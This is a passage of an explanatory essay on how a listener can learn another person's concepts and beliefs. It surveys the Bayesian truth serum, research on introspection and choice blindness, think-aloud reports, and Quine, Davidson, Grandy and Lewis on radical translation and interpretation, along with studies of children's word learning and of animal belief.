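Not every false claim was a lie. With the serum, 54% of people in one experiment still claimed to recognise "interjunction", probably because they mistook it for "interjection". Carelessness also caused some false claims, and people with the serum spent almost a minute longer on the first survey. The list of invented items in the later experiments included "capacitance", which is a real term in electronics, so some people who claimed to recognise it were probably honest. The serum reduced claims to recognise "capacitance" by 27 percentage points and recognition of Vicente Fox, a former president of Mexico, by 19 points, so it may have made some people too cautious.

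### The shared picture behind the serum

The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that people start with the same beliefs about the population and revise them based only on their own opinion. If so, everyone who gives the same honest answer should make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec note that, in practice, predictions vary considerably among people who share an opinion.

The serum can reward lying when this assumption fails badly. Suppose a secret believer in ghosts thinks only 5% of people share the belief but expects everyone else to predict 40%. This person expects "yes" to score about $\log(0.05/0.40) \approx -2.1$ and "no" about $\log(0.95/0.60) \approx 0.46$, so the serum gives them another reason to hide the belief.

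The serum also requires each person to expect others to answer honestly. In the first experiment, Weaver and Prelec calculated the scores the serum would have given people who were paid ten cents per item without it. Claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored $+0.23$ on average, because so many people did it.

People must also understand the question the same way. If villagers mean different things by "ghost", one person's "yes" is little help in predicting another's answer. The serum can therefore make people more honest only if they already share a rough picture of one another and of the things in question. This is close to DelRivo's third precondition, a shared ontology.

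Weaver and Prelec warn that even large payments may not get people to tell the truth when it carries a stigma. The serum is also hard to combine with randomised response, because paying people according to their answers makes it difficult to keep them anonymous. Both methods also require a researcher to write the question in advance. If a community believes in something outsiders have never heard of, and prefers not to mention it, the researcher won't know to ask about it.

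## Is an honest speaker enough?

People can be wrong about why they think what they think. They can also sincerely state one view and reason with another. In either case, a listener can get the speaker's ontology wrong even though the speaker hasn't lied.

### Why did you choose those stockings?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

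In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Eight such pairs roughly doubled how often students gave the answers the pairs hinted at (Tide, for "ocean" and "moon"), from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

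Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain their own judgements don't look up a memory of how they made them. Instead, they work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement, as an outsider would. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, gave women a long file about a job applicant. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence them. The correlations were:

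| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three judgements, the readers' reports were almost useless. Each correlation compares only five facts, so the low figures are imprecise, but the readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses matched closely on all four judgements.

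Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. A listener can use the same test. If the stranger on the train explains how they tell a ghost from a draught, the explanation may be no more accurate than a neighbour's guess about how people in general do it.

Some of these results have other explanations. Nisbett and Wilson admit that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. They accept that people know what they are attending to and feeling, and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. But they doubt that people know the processes that produce these.

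### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the group, but it can't show that any particular shopper was wrong about her own reasons. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect this error in individuals. The researchers showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had just rejected, and then asked why they had chosen it.

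People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Even when the researchers counted everyone who later said they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. With unlimited time and two dissimilar faces, people still noticed no more than 27% of the switches at the time.

The rest of the time, people explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a switch, found no difference between those explanations and the others in detail, emotion or confidence. Some people gave reasons that fit only the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Other reasons fit only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Many were too general to assign to either face.

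Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that some people had noticed the switches but were too polite to say so. The researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and invited people to pick out any photographs that might have been switched. Before explaining the trick, they also described an imaginary experiment with the same switches, and 84% of the people who had noticed nothing said they would have spotted them. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found similar results with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the researchers swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

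These people were wrong about which concepts they used, but none of this suggests that they were wrong about what exists. Someone who invents a reason about dark hair has the concept of dark hair, just as the person who lied about the spade had the concept of a neighbour. A listener who asked these people how they judge faces could correctly record that they have concepts of hair, smiles and earrings, and then wrongly conclude that they use hair colour to decide who is attractive.

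### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked the wrong questions. In their model, people can reliably report only what they are attending to, or attended to very recently, because that information is still in short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report getting 315 as an intermediate result, because they had to remember it, but they can't report how they knew that 3 plus 4 is 7, because that answer came straight from long-term memory with no steps to notice.

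People can't answer questions about causes, habits and hypothetical situations just by remembering. The shoppers had probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they had no such thought to remember. A student who named Tide couldn't remember why students in another group had named it less often, because the student had never compared the groups. But people can nearly always think of an answer to such questions, and they may not realise they are guessing.

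Reports of current thoughts do much better. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people sorted cards and stated the rule they were using on each trial. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

The wording of a question matters even when the question is about a recent thought. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone solved a puzzle by first aiming for an intermediate goal. A "yes" to "Did you aim for this?" is weak evidence, because a person could say yes without remembering anything. The evidence is stronger if they name the goal themselves, and stronger still if they mention it unprompted. But a goal they don't mention may still have played a part. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a record of what someone says is reliable "only for what it positively contains".

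This reply fits Nisbett and Wilson's results, but it doesn't show that their subjects could have reported the real influences if asked at the right moment. Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that no one had yet done the experiments needed to find out what the subjects were attending to.

Thinking aloud could also change the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. People who simply said their thoughts as they worked did about as well as people who worked in silence (the correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03), though they took longer. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent group, which suggests that explaining changed how they thought. The first result is reassuring, but it doesn't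 show that the reports are complete, because a person can solve a problem equally well with and without talking and still leave out much of how they did it.

### What an inventory is made from

Researchers usually build an ontology from answers to general questions, such as "Do you believe in ghosts?" or "What kinds of illness are there?" In Ericsson and Simon's classification, such answers are about as far as possible from reports of current thoughts. A person can give them without recalling a time when they thought about a ghost or an illness.

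The answers still have some value. "There are ghosts" is a claim about the world, and a person can sincerely make it without knowing anything about how their mind works. But such a general answer is weak evidence of whether they use the concept outside an interview. Remarks people make while doing something else are better evidence of that. When the stranger on the train blamed the ghost for the crooked pictures, they were using the concept to explain something. The Tzeltal speakers who volunteered that certain plants "go together" were collecting them at the time. Follow-up questions about why someone believes in ghosts, or how they recognise one, are the most likely to produce a theory made up on the spot.

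### A God who answers one prayer at a time

In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) compared what university students said about God with how they understood stories about God. (Keil is the psychologist who studied sentences like "The cow is an hour long".) The students belonged to various religions or none, and those who didn't believe in God answered as if God existed.

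On a questionnaire, 94% of the students said that God knows everything and can do several mental tasks at once. None said that God is in one place at a time. The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy swimming in a river gets his leg stuck between two rocks and prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but soon pushes one of the rocks aside.

After each story, the students had about two seconds to say whether various pieces of information had been in it. For this story, one item was that God had just finished answering another prayer when he helped the boy. That wasn't in the story, and a God who can do everything at once wouldn't need to finish one prayer before answering another. Students wrongly said that items like this had been in the stories 61% of the time, compared with 14% for ordinary facts. They remembered God as moving from place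 to place, doing one thing at a time and struggling to hear over loud noises.

The story's wording may have encouraged the mistake. In it, God helped "before long", *though* he was answering another prayer, which suggests that the other prayer delayed him. Barrett and Keil tested for this by telling the same stories to 15 other students with a computer called Uncomp in place of God. Uncomp's sensors cover every square centimetre of the earth, and it can do many things in many places at once. These students passed a quiz on what Uncomp could do, but still gave it human limits 51% of the time.

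The difference between 61% and 51% was statistically significant after Barrett and Keil adjusted for errors on ordinary facts, so the students' idea of God seems to have played some part. But the wording probably mattered too. If we subtract the error rate on ordinary facts from each figure, the effect for Uncomp is about two thirds the size of the effect for God. The Uncomp effect could come partly from a general habit of treating any agent as a person, as Barrett and Keil suspect, and partly from the way people normally read stories, but the experiment can't separate the two.

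A third group answered questions about God's abilities just before hearing the stories. Their error rate was 53%, so reminding people of their stated beliefs helped a little. Individuals also varied widely. One member of this group got 91% of the God items right and another got 27%, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's idea of God.

Research on religious thinking offers other evidence for a gap of this kind. Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) review this research and report that adults clearly distinguish God's mind from human minds in explicit answers, but much less so in implicit responses. Barlev and colleagues (2019) describe the suggestion that people first form ideas of extraordinary beings by adapting their concept of a person. If so, people may keep using the ordinary concept after they have learned the doctrine.

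Quine's test would not detect the difference, as with the ghost that became a recording in the walls, because "God exists" is on the list either way. A listener who relied on the questionnaire would record only one of the two views.

### Scientists in a hurry

Time pressure can reveal a similar gap. Physical scientists generally reject explanations of nature in terms of purpose, such as the idea that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations as true or false, and made some of them answer quickly. The hurried scientists accepted more unwarranted purpose-based explanations, though they still did well on control items.

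The Psychologist reports that a follow-up study found the same tendency in humanities academics. They accepted fewer of these explanations than college students did, and no more than the scientists did. Education seems to reduce the tendency, but scientific training doesn't seem to reduce it further.

Kelemen and her colleagues suggest that explaining things by purpose is a default that people learn to override. If so, the scientists' considered answers would correct a view they never quite lost. The control items make it unlikely that the hurried scientists were simply careless. But someone reading fast might take "so that" to mean "with the result that", and trees do produce oxygen with the result that animals can breathe. Hurrying can also lead people into tempting mistakes that don't reflect any belief, such as saying that seven eights are 54.

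### Which view is the belief?

Suppose a student sincerely says that God can answer every prayer at once, but remembers a story as if God had to finish one prayer before starting another. What does the student believe?

One answer is that people believe the view they state. If someone points out the conflict, the student will probably correct their memory of the story and keep the theology. Given time, the scientists also reject most of the explanations that tempted them. On this view, the working assumptions are shortcuts that people use but don't endorse. Someone who enters a dark room during a power cut may reach for the light switch, but it would be odd to say that they believe the power is on.

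People can state a view honestly without ever using it. A child can repeat that the earth is round without drawing any conclusions from it, and the Dorze say that leopards keep Christian fasts but still guard their livestock from them on fast days. If a doctrine never affects what someone expects, remembers or does, it may be little more than a sentence they have learned to accept. Barrett and Keil worried that direct questions would produce "theological correctness", so they used stories to find the idea of God that people use in daily life.

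Perhaps the working view is the real belief, as we often assume when we judge other people. If a man says there are no ghosts but won't go down to his cellar at night, his friends may conclude that he believes in them after all. But he might just be afraid of the dark. Working views also change with the task. The students treated God as more limited when they recalled stories than when they filled in a questionnaire, and somewhat less limited when they had just been thinking about God's abilities. It isn't obvious why only one of these tasks should reveal the true belief.

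The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that whether someone believes something sometimes has no yes-or-no answer. In his view, believing something means being disposed to say it, rely on it, draw conclusions from it and feel surprised if it turns out false. Most believers have most of these dispositions. Someone who has only some of them is in between, and once we have described which ones they have, there is no further fact about whether they really believe it. A critic could say that this avoids the question, since the student sincerely asserts that God is unlimited and would be annoyed to hear that they only half believe it.

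For someone making an inventory, Schwitzgebel's answer is probably the most useful, because it keeps information the other two lose. The entry for the student could read "says that God can do everything at once; remembers stories as if God does one thing at a time". A listener can use the first half to work out what the student would defend in an argument, and the second to predict how the student will retell a story. This fits DelRivo's point that an agent need not have exactly one ontology. Asking the student more questions won't necessarily complete the entry, because the second half came from mistakes the student didn't know they were making.

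## What can be learned without a common language?

Most of the listeners discussed so far either understood the speaker's words or could find someone who did. In 1960 Quine asked how much a listener could learn without that help. He used the term "radical translation" for translating a completely unknown language using only what people say and do and what is happening around them. He admitted that linguists never face the task in this pure form, because they can usually find a chain of interpreters.

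### A rabbit runs past

In Quine's story, a rabbit runs past, a villager says "Gavagai", and a linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She can't learn enough just by waiting for more remarks, because the language may have separate words for animals, white things and rabbits, and a villager who sees a white rabbit will probably say only one of them. To find out whether the others apply too, she has to say the words herself and see whether villagers agree.

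She therefore needs to recognise yes and no. Gestures are a poor guide, since in some places they mean nearly the opposite of what she would expect. Suppose villagers usually answer her with either "evet" or "yok". She can repeat a villager's remark to him, and if he says "evet", the word probably means yes, because he has just said the same thing. She can also reply to his remarks with each word in turn and see which one he takes more calmly.

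Now she can test her guess. Villagers say "evet" to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and "yok" when there is only an owl. Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the range of stimulation that would prompt a yes, together with the range that would prompt a no. He refers to stimulation rather than rabbits because a good fake rabbit would also get an "evet". If "Gavagai" has nearly the same stimulus meaning for the villagers as "Rabbit" has for the linguist, she has translated a sentence. She could still be wrong, because villagers might say "evet" when they see only a kind of fly that stays near rabbits, and she may not know about the fly.

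She can also learn a few logical words. If adding a word to any short sentence makes villagers reject it when they had accepted it, and accept it when they had rejected it, the word means "not". If a word joins two sentences into one that villagers accept only when they accept both, it means "and".

### Parts and stages

The linguist knows when villagers will say "Gavagai", but she doesn't yet know what kind of thing they take a gavagai to be. Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit. So is a rabbit stage, a brief slice of a rabbit's life, like a frame of a film. Villagers who believed in rabbit parts or rabbit stages, but had no word for whole rabbits, would say "evet" and "yok" on exactly the same occasions.

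Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. The obvious next step is to point at an ear, then at a foot, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" But the linguist must first work out which village expression means "is the same as", and she can translate that in more than one way too:

| What the linguist asks | If a gavagai is a rabbit | If it is a rabbit part | If it is a rabbit stage |
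|---|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai?" | Is there a rabbit? | Is there an undetached rabbit part? | Is there a rabbit stage? |
| "Is this the same gavagai as that?" | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Is this part of the same rabbit as that? | Is this a stage of the same rabbit as that? |

The villager says "evet" to both questions, and that answer is correct on all three translations. In the notation of Quine's test for ontology, the first translation of the village expression is simply $x = y$, while the second is:

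$$\exists r\,(\text{Rabbit}(r) \land \text{PartOf}(x,r) \land \text{PartOf}(y,r))$$

Argle reinterpreted "the same hole" in much the same way when he said that holes were linings.

Quine's test is therefore hard to use on the villagers. It depends on finding the speaker's equivalents of "there is something that" and "is the same as", which are among the expressions whose translation yes-and-no answers don't settle. A linguist can use such answers to identify the villagers' words for "not" and "and", but not to determine what their variables range over.

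As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine held that there is no fact for the linguist to find, not just that she can't find it. He thought that all the facts about meaning lie in people's observable behaviour and their dispositions to behave, and those fit every column of the table. He extended the claim to whole sentences far removed from observation, where he thought two equally good translation manuals could even translate the same sentence in ways that can't both be true.

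Quine argued that even someone who grew up with both languages could not settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit". That person has a private way of matching the two languages, and a second bilingual could match them differently while speaking each language in just the same way. Linguists also prefer to translate a short word as the name of a whole, conspicuous thing. Quine had no objection to this as a working habit, but he denied that it was a discovery about the villagers.

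Other philosophers have looked for evidence that Quine missed. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) discusses counterexamples proposed by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor. Evans looked at how words combine. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part" and another village word means "white", villagers should accept "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If they don't, the translator has to change "white" to something like "part of a white animal", and then find a version that also works for huts and clouds. Each repair makes the odd translation less attractive, though a determined defender of Quine can keep adding more.

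### The ketch and the yawl

Davidson replaced radical translation with radical interpretation, in which the interpreter has to work out what the speaker believes as well as what their words mean. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1974), the evidence is that the speaker holds certain sentences true, so the interpreter needs some way to separate meaning from belief.

In Davidson's example, you and a companion see a ketch sail by, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but on a yawl the smaller one stands further back. Your companion may have misjudged where the smaller mast was, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks the second explanation is more plausible.

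Some invented numbers show why the view matters. Suppose that 2% of people have the two words the wrong way round and everyone else has them right. If people misjudge the mast one time in a hundred in good light, the chance that your companion has swapped the words is:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.99}{0.02 \times 0.99 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.67$$

In fog, where people might misjudge it one time in five, the chance is only about 8%, so your companion probably couldn't see properly.

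You can do this because you already understand nearly everything else your companion says. An interpreter who knows none of the speaker's words lacks this background and, according to Davidson, can start only by assuming that the two of them agree about most things. The interpreter notes when the speaker holds a sentence true and takes what the interpreter believes is the case on those occasions as a first guess at what the sentence means. The guesses must fit together into a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. If the theory implies that the speaker is wrong in a way that is hard to explain, the interpreter revises it.

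This assumption is the principle of charity. The name suggests generosity, but Davidson says that "charity is forced on us", because an interpreter who allowed that the speaker might be wrong about nearly everything could never begin. Charity isn't supposed to remove all disagreement. Two people can disagree about whether a ghost is on the stairs only if they agree about what stairs are. (Davidson also used charity to attack the idea of radically different conceptual schemes.)

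### Explicable mistakes

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in the late 1950s. His rule was simpler: a name refers to whoever makes the largest number of the statements a speaker makes with it true. In his example, someone called Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, and was married to Boadicea. Julius Caesar makes the most of these statements true, so "Caesar" names him, and Charles is wrong about the marriage. If "Caesar" meant Boadicea's husband, Charles would be right about the marriage but wrong about nearly everything else.

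Quine gave similar advice about whole communities. If a translation makes villagers say that all rabbits are reincarnated men, he would accept it only if avoiding that result made the rest of the translation manual much more complicated. When a translated claim is silly enough, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. Keesing's work on *mana* is a good argument for this advice.

Counting a speaker as right wherever possible would, if taken too far, remove ghosts from every speaker's ontology. An interpreter who doesn't believe in ghosts might decide that "ghost" is just the speaker's word for a draught. Nearly everything the speaker said about cold spots and moving pictures would then be true, and the interpreter would have no belief in ghosts to record.

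In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity, which is that an interpreter should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world in much the same way as the interpreter's own. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is holding a martini glass full of water and isn't a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Grandy thinks it is better to say that Paul made an understandable mistake about the man in front of him than to make Paul right by saying he was talking about the man in the garden.

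The principle of humanity gives a better result for the stranger too. People who grow up in a house where everyone blames odd noises on a dead grandmother will often believe in her ghost. An interpreter who would probably have believed the same in their place can attribute the belief to them without sharing it.

Grandy's objection works best against a rule that simply counts truths. It is less clearly effective against Davidson, who tells interpreters to allow for "explicable error". The two principles may differ mainly in emphasis, but the emphasis matters to someone making an inventory, because the entries most worth having are often beliefs the listener thinks are false.

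### Everything physical about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body and his whole physical history. The interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis uses this case to ask how far the physical facts settle the facts about Karl's mind and language. He isn't offering a method for fieldwork, since nobody could do this in practice.

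He proposes six principles that a correct interpretation should satisfy, at least approximately:

- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants what he ought to, allowing for the life he has led.
- **Rationalization:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** he tries not to say a sentence unless it is true, and expects the same of the people he talks to.
- **Generativity:** a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
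- **Manifestation:** he is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy.
- **Triangle:** his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

This version of charity is close to Grandy's humanity. Lewis suggests that there should be one way of learning from evidence, $\mathcal{M}$, that roughly accounts for both parties:

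$$\mathcal{M}(\text{our evidence}) \approx \text{our beliefs} \qquad \mathcal{M}(\text{Karl's evidence}) \approx \text{Karl's beliefs}$$

If Karl's evidence was misleading, the interpreter should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. This is only an approximation, because upbringing also affects how people reason and what they value. For instance, Karl may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisations, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

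Lewis thinks Davidson relies too heavily on what people say. He prefers to start with everything Karl does, of which speech is only one part, and to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and the evidence he has had. The interpreter works out what Karl's words mean only after that. Suppose Karl shouts "Ionlay!" If he wants to shout it only when there is a lion, believes there is a lion when he hears others shout it, and thinks they have the same habits, the word probably means that a lion is present.

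This order helps when a speaker might be lying. DelRivo's method needs the speaker to be honest at the start, whereas Lewis's interpreter can find out from Karl's other behaviour whether he is honest. A villager who says there are no rabbits in the valley, and then sets snares for them there, shows that he doesn't believe what he said. Real interpreters know far less than Lewis's, but they can also watch what people do.

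In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as though Karl were the only being of his kind. An interpreter can also use facts about others like him. (The philosopher David Chalmers has since discussed how similar ideas might apply to AI systems.)

Lewis accepts that some questions have no single answer, even given all the physical facts. The meanings of Karl's whole sentences may not settle what each word refers to, so there may be no single answer to Quine's question of whether a word refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts. Two interpretations may also balance the principles differently, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But Lewis refuses to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still give Karl different beliefs. He says a proof that they could would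 show only that we had not yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo and doesn't argue for it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis later came to think that some properties are more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use. Being a rabbit is more natural than being an undetached rabbit part, so "gavagai" would mean "rabbit". The encyclopedia illustrates the idea with Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to green things up to some date and to blue things afterwards. Nothing anyone said before that date could show whether they meant "green" or "grue" by "green", but "green" is the more natural candidate because green things have more in common with one another than grue things do. Quine could ask why natural properties should decide what the villagers mean. Lewis's answer also assumes that the world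 has natural kinds independently of how we describe it, which not everyone accepts.

### What two-year-olds guess

Every child starts out without a common language, yet children don't seem to spend long considering whether a word refers to rabbits or to stages of rabbits. Carey (1997), in *Do constraints on word meanings reflect*, notes that each use of a new word fits a vast number of possible meanings, yet children often settle on the adult meaning after one or a few encounters. They must be ignoring most of the possibilities.

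Quine suggested that very young children don't yet divide the world into separate objects, so "Mama" and "water" work in much the same way for them. On this view, children learn to think about objects by learning the grammar used to talk about objects, such as "a", "another" and "the same". English grammar treats objects and stuff differently, so we say "a cup" and "two cups", but "some sand" and not "two sands".

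Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested this in three experiments. They showed two-year-olds either an unfamiliar solid object, such as a T-shaped metal pipe fitting, or an unfamiliar substance without a fixed shape, such as hair gel arranged in a pattern, and gave it a made-up name. The child then chose which of two other things had the same name. One matched the original in shape and number but was made of something else. The other was the same material in several pieces or piles.

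The children applied the name of a solid object according to shape and number, so a plastic T had the same name as the metal one, but a few bits of metal did not. For substances, they ignored shape and number. Children who hadn't yet learned the grammatical difference between "a cup" and "some sand" did this just as well as those who had, and it made no difference whether the researchers' sentences contained grammatical clues. In the third experiment, the researchers left out the name, and the children's choices no longer followed the same pattern. This shows that children who heard a name were doing more than picking whatever looked most similar.

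In *Possible names*, Bloom (1994) describes the procedure that Soja and her colleagues proposed. A child who hears a new word first checks whether the speaker could be talking about a solid object. If so, the child concludes that the word refers to whole objects of that type. If the speaker could be talking about a non-solid substance, the child concludes that the word refers to portions of that substance. A child who followed this procedure would guess "rabbit" without considering "rabbit part".

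Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones gave more weight to shape and grammar. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) reports their finding that by the age of three, children extend a noun for an object to things of the same shape, but extend an adjective by colour or texture. Perhaps children learn from their first few dozen nouns that names for solid things go with shape. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida (2003) report that children aged two and a half to three extend names for rigid things by shape, and names for moulded lotion or hair gel by material and colour. Children could show this pattern because of what they already knew about objects or because of what they had learned from nouns.

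One way to separate these explanations is to test children who speak Japanese, which, unlike English, doesn't grammatically distinguish nouns for objects from nouns for stuff. In *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, Imai and Gentner (1997) repeated the experiment with English and Japanese speakers at about two, two and a half and four years old, and with adults. They used complex objects such as a wooden whisk, simple objects such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax, and substances such as sand in an S shape.

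From the age of two, children in both groups treated complex objects differently from substances. This suggests that children don't get the distinction from grammar, since Japanese grammar doesn't mark it. But language seemed to affect less obvious cases. English speakers tended to extend the name of a lump of wax to other things of that shape, while Japanese speakers were more inclined to extend it to other pieces of wax.

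In 2009 Li, Dunham and Carey gave a reason to doubt that English and Japanese speakers see a lump of wax differently. In five experiments they again found a difference between speakers of the two types of language, and extended it to Mandarin, which resembles Japanese in this respect. When people in a sixth experiment judged the things without having to interpret a noun, the difference disappeared. The researchers suggest that English speakers assume a new noun is the kind that takes "a", because most of the English nouns they know are, and so take it to name an object. On this account, the speakers interpret new words differently but may think about wax in the same way, so a listener who relied on naming tasks alone could have recorded two ontologies where there was only one.

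These experiments count heavily against Quine's account of childhood, at least for the distinction between solid objects and substances, but they don't refute his claim about translation. The plastic T contained undetached T parts and the loose bits of metal didn't, so a child who took the new word to mean "undetached part of a T" could also have chosen the plastic T. Quine could say that the experimenters merely assumed the normal translation, as the linguist does.

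Still, the results help a linguist in practice. The villagers had to guess what "gavagai" meant when they were two-year-olds, and they probably made the same guess that she did. Her preference for whole rabbits would then reflect a habit she shares with the villagers, not just with other linguists. That preference would be much less useful if the speakers weren't human.

### The dog and the oak tree

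Babies can't answer questions in any language, so researchers watch where they look. Rips and Hespos (2015) review experiments in which infants anticipate the distinctive behaviour of liquids and other non-solid substances. In one study, five-month-olds watched someone tilt a glass that held either coloured water or a solid that looked the same. They then saw the contents either pour out or tumble out in one piece, and they looked longer when the contents didn't behave as the tilting had suggested. Infants seem to expect liquids and solids to behave differently months before they can name either. But looking longer shows only that they noticed a difference, and researchers still have to decide whether to call whatever produced that reaction a concept of a liquid.

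Philosophers have argued about the same problem in dogs. In 1973 Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple nearby. The dog doesn't see this, puts its paws on the oak and barks up into the branches. Malcolm says that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and that this would be perfectly correct. (He denied that the dog formulates the thought to itself, which he regarded as a separate matter.)

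Davidson disagreed. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he accepted that we explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them, but argued that a creature can't have thoughts unless it can interpret someone else's speech. One of his reasons is that an animal's behaviour doesn't support the fine distinctions we make between beliefs. We say that a dog knows its master is home. If the master is Mr Smith, a bank president, does the dog also know that Mr Smith is home, or that the bank president is? We could ask a person, but Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle the question for a dog. Malcolm's dog raises the same difficulty, since the oak might also be the oldest tree in the garden.

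That argument shows that our descriptions of the dog's belief are too precise, but the dog may still have a belief. A dog may sort the world in ways that no English word matches, and "oak tree" may be only the nearest label we have.

Davidson's deeper argument is that having a belief requires understanding that it could be false. This understanding requires the concept of belief, which he thought a creature could get only by interpreting what others say. Three-year-olds are a problem for this view. Many fail tests that ask them to say that another person believes something false, yet few parents would deny that a three-year-old who asks for the biscuits in the cupboard has beliefs about where the biscuits are. Davidson could reply that three-year-olds already talk and that the concept comes by degrees, but this reply makes it harder to explain why a dog should lack the concept entirely.

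Daniel Dennett avoids the dispute by asking what attributing beliefs is useful for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways of predicting what something will do. For a pot on a stove, we use physics. For an alarm clock, it is easier to assume it will do what it was designed to do. For a person or a chess computer, it is often best to work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this last approach the intentional stance, and he thinks anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way counts as having beliefs.

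Malcolm's dog qualifies easily. If we assume that the dog wants the cat and thinks the cat is up the oak, we can predict that the dog will keep barking at the oak, and that it will run to the maple if the cat yowls from there. We would have no hope of predicting this from the state of the dog's muscles and nerves. DelRivo describes this pragmatic approach to animals in the XLab essay.

Choosing interpretations by how well they predict behaviour doesn't produce a unique inventory. "The dog thinks the cat is up the oak" and "the dog thinks the thing it was chasing is up the tall thing" predict the same barking. On Dennett's view, if two interpretations predict the dog's behaviour equally well, there is no further fact about which is true. He allows that one interpretation sometimes turns out to be much better, "but don't count on it". He thus reaches Quine's conclusion by considering the usefulness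 of interpretations rather than translation. Lewis would expect fewer ties, because his interpreter can also use facts about what is happening inside the dog and how it came to be that way.

Experiments can rule out some of the descriptions that fit an animal's behaviour equally well. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a dog that runs to the door at six o'clock expects its owner or whoever feeds it. The researcher could ask a neighbour to feed the dog for a month while the owner is at home, then watch how it greets each of them. If it ignores the owner and runs to the neighbour, "whoever feeds it" is the better description. If it still runs to its owner, "my owner" fits, but so do "the person who smells like this" and many other descriptions.

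## Do people who use the same words have the same concepts?

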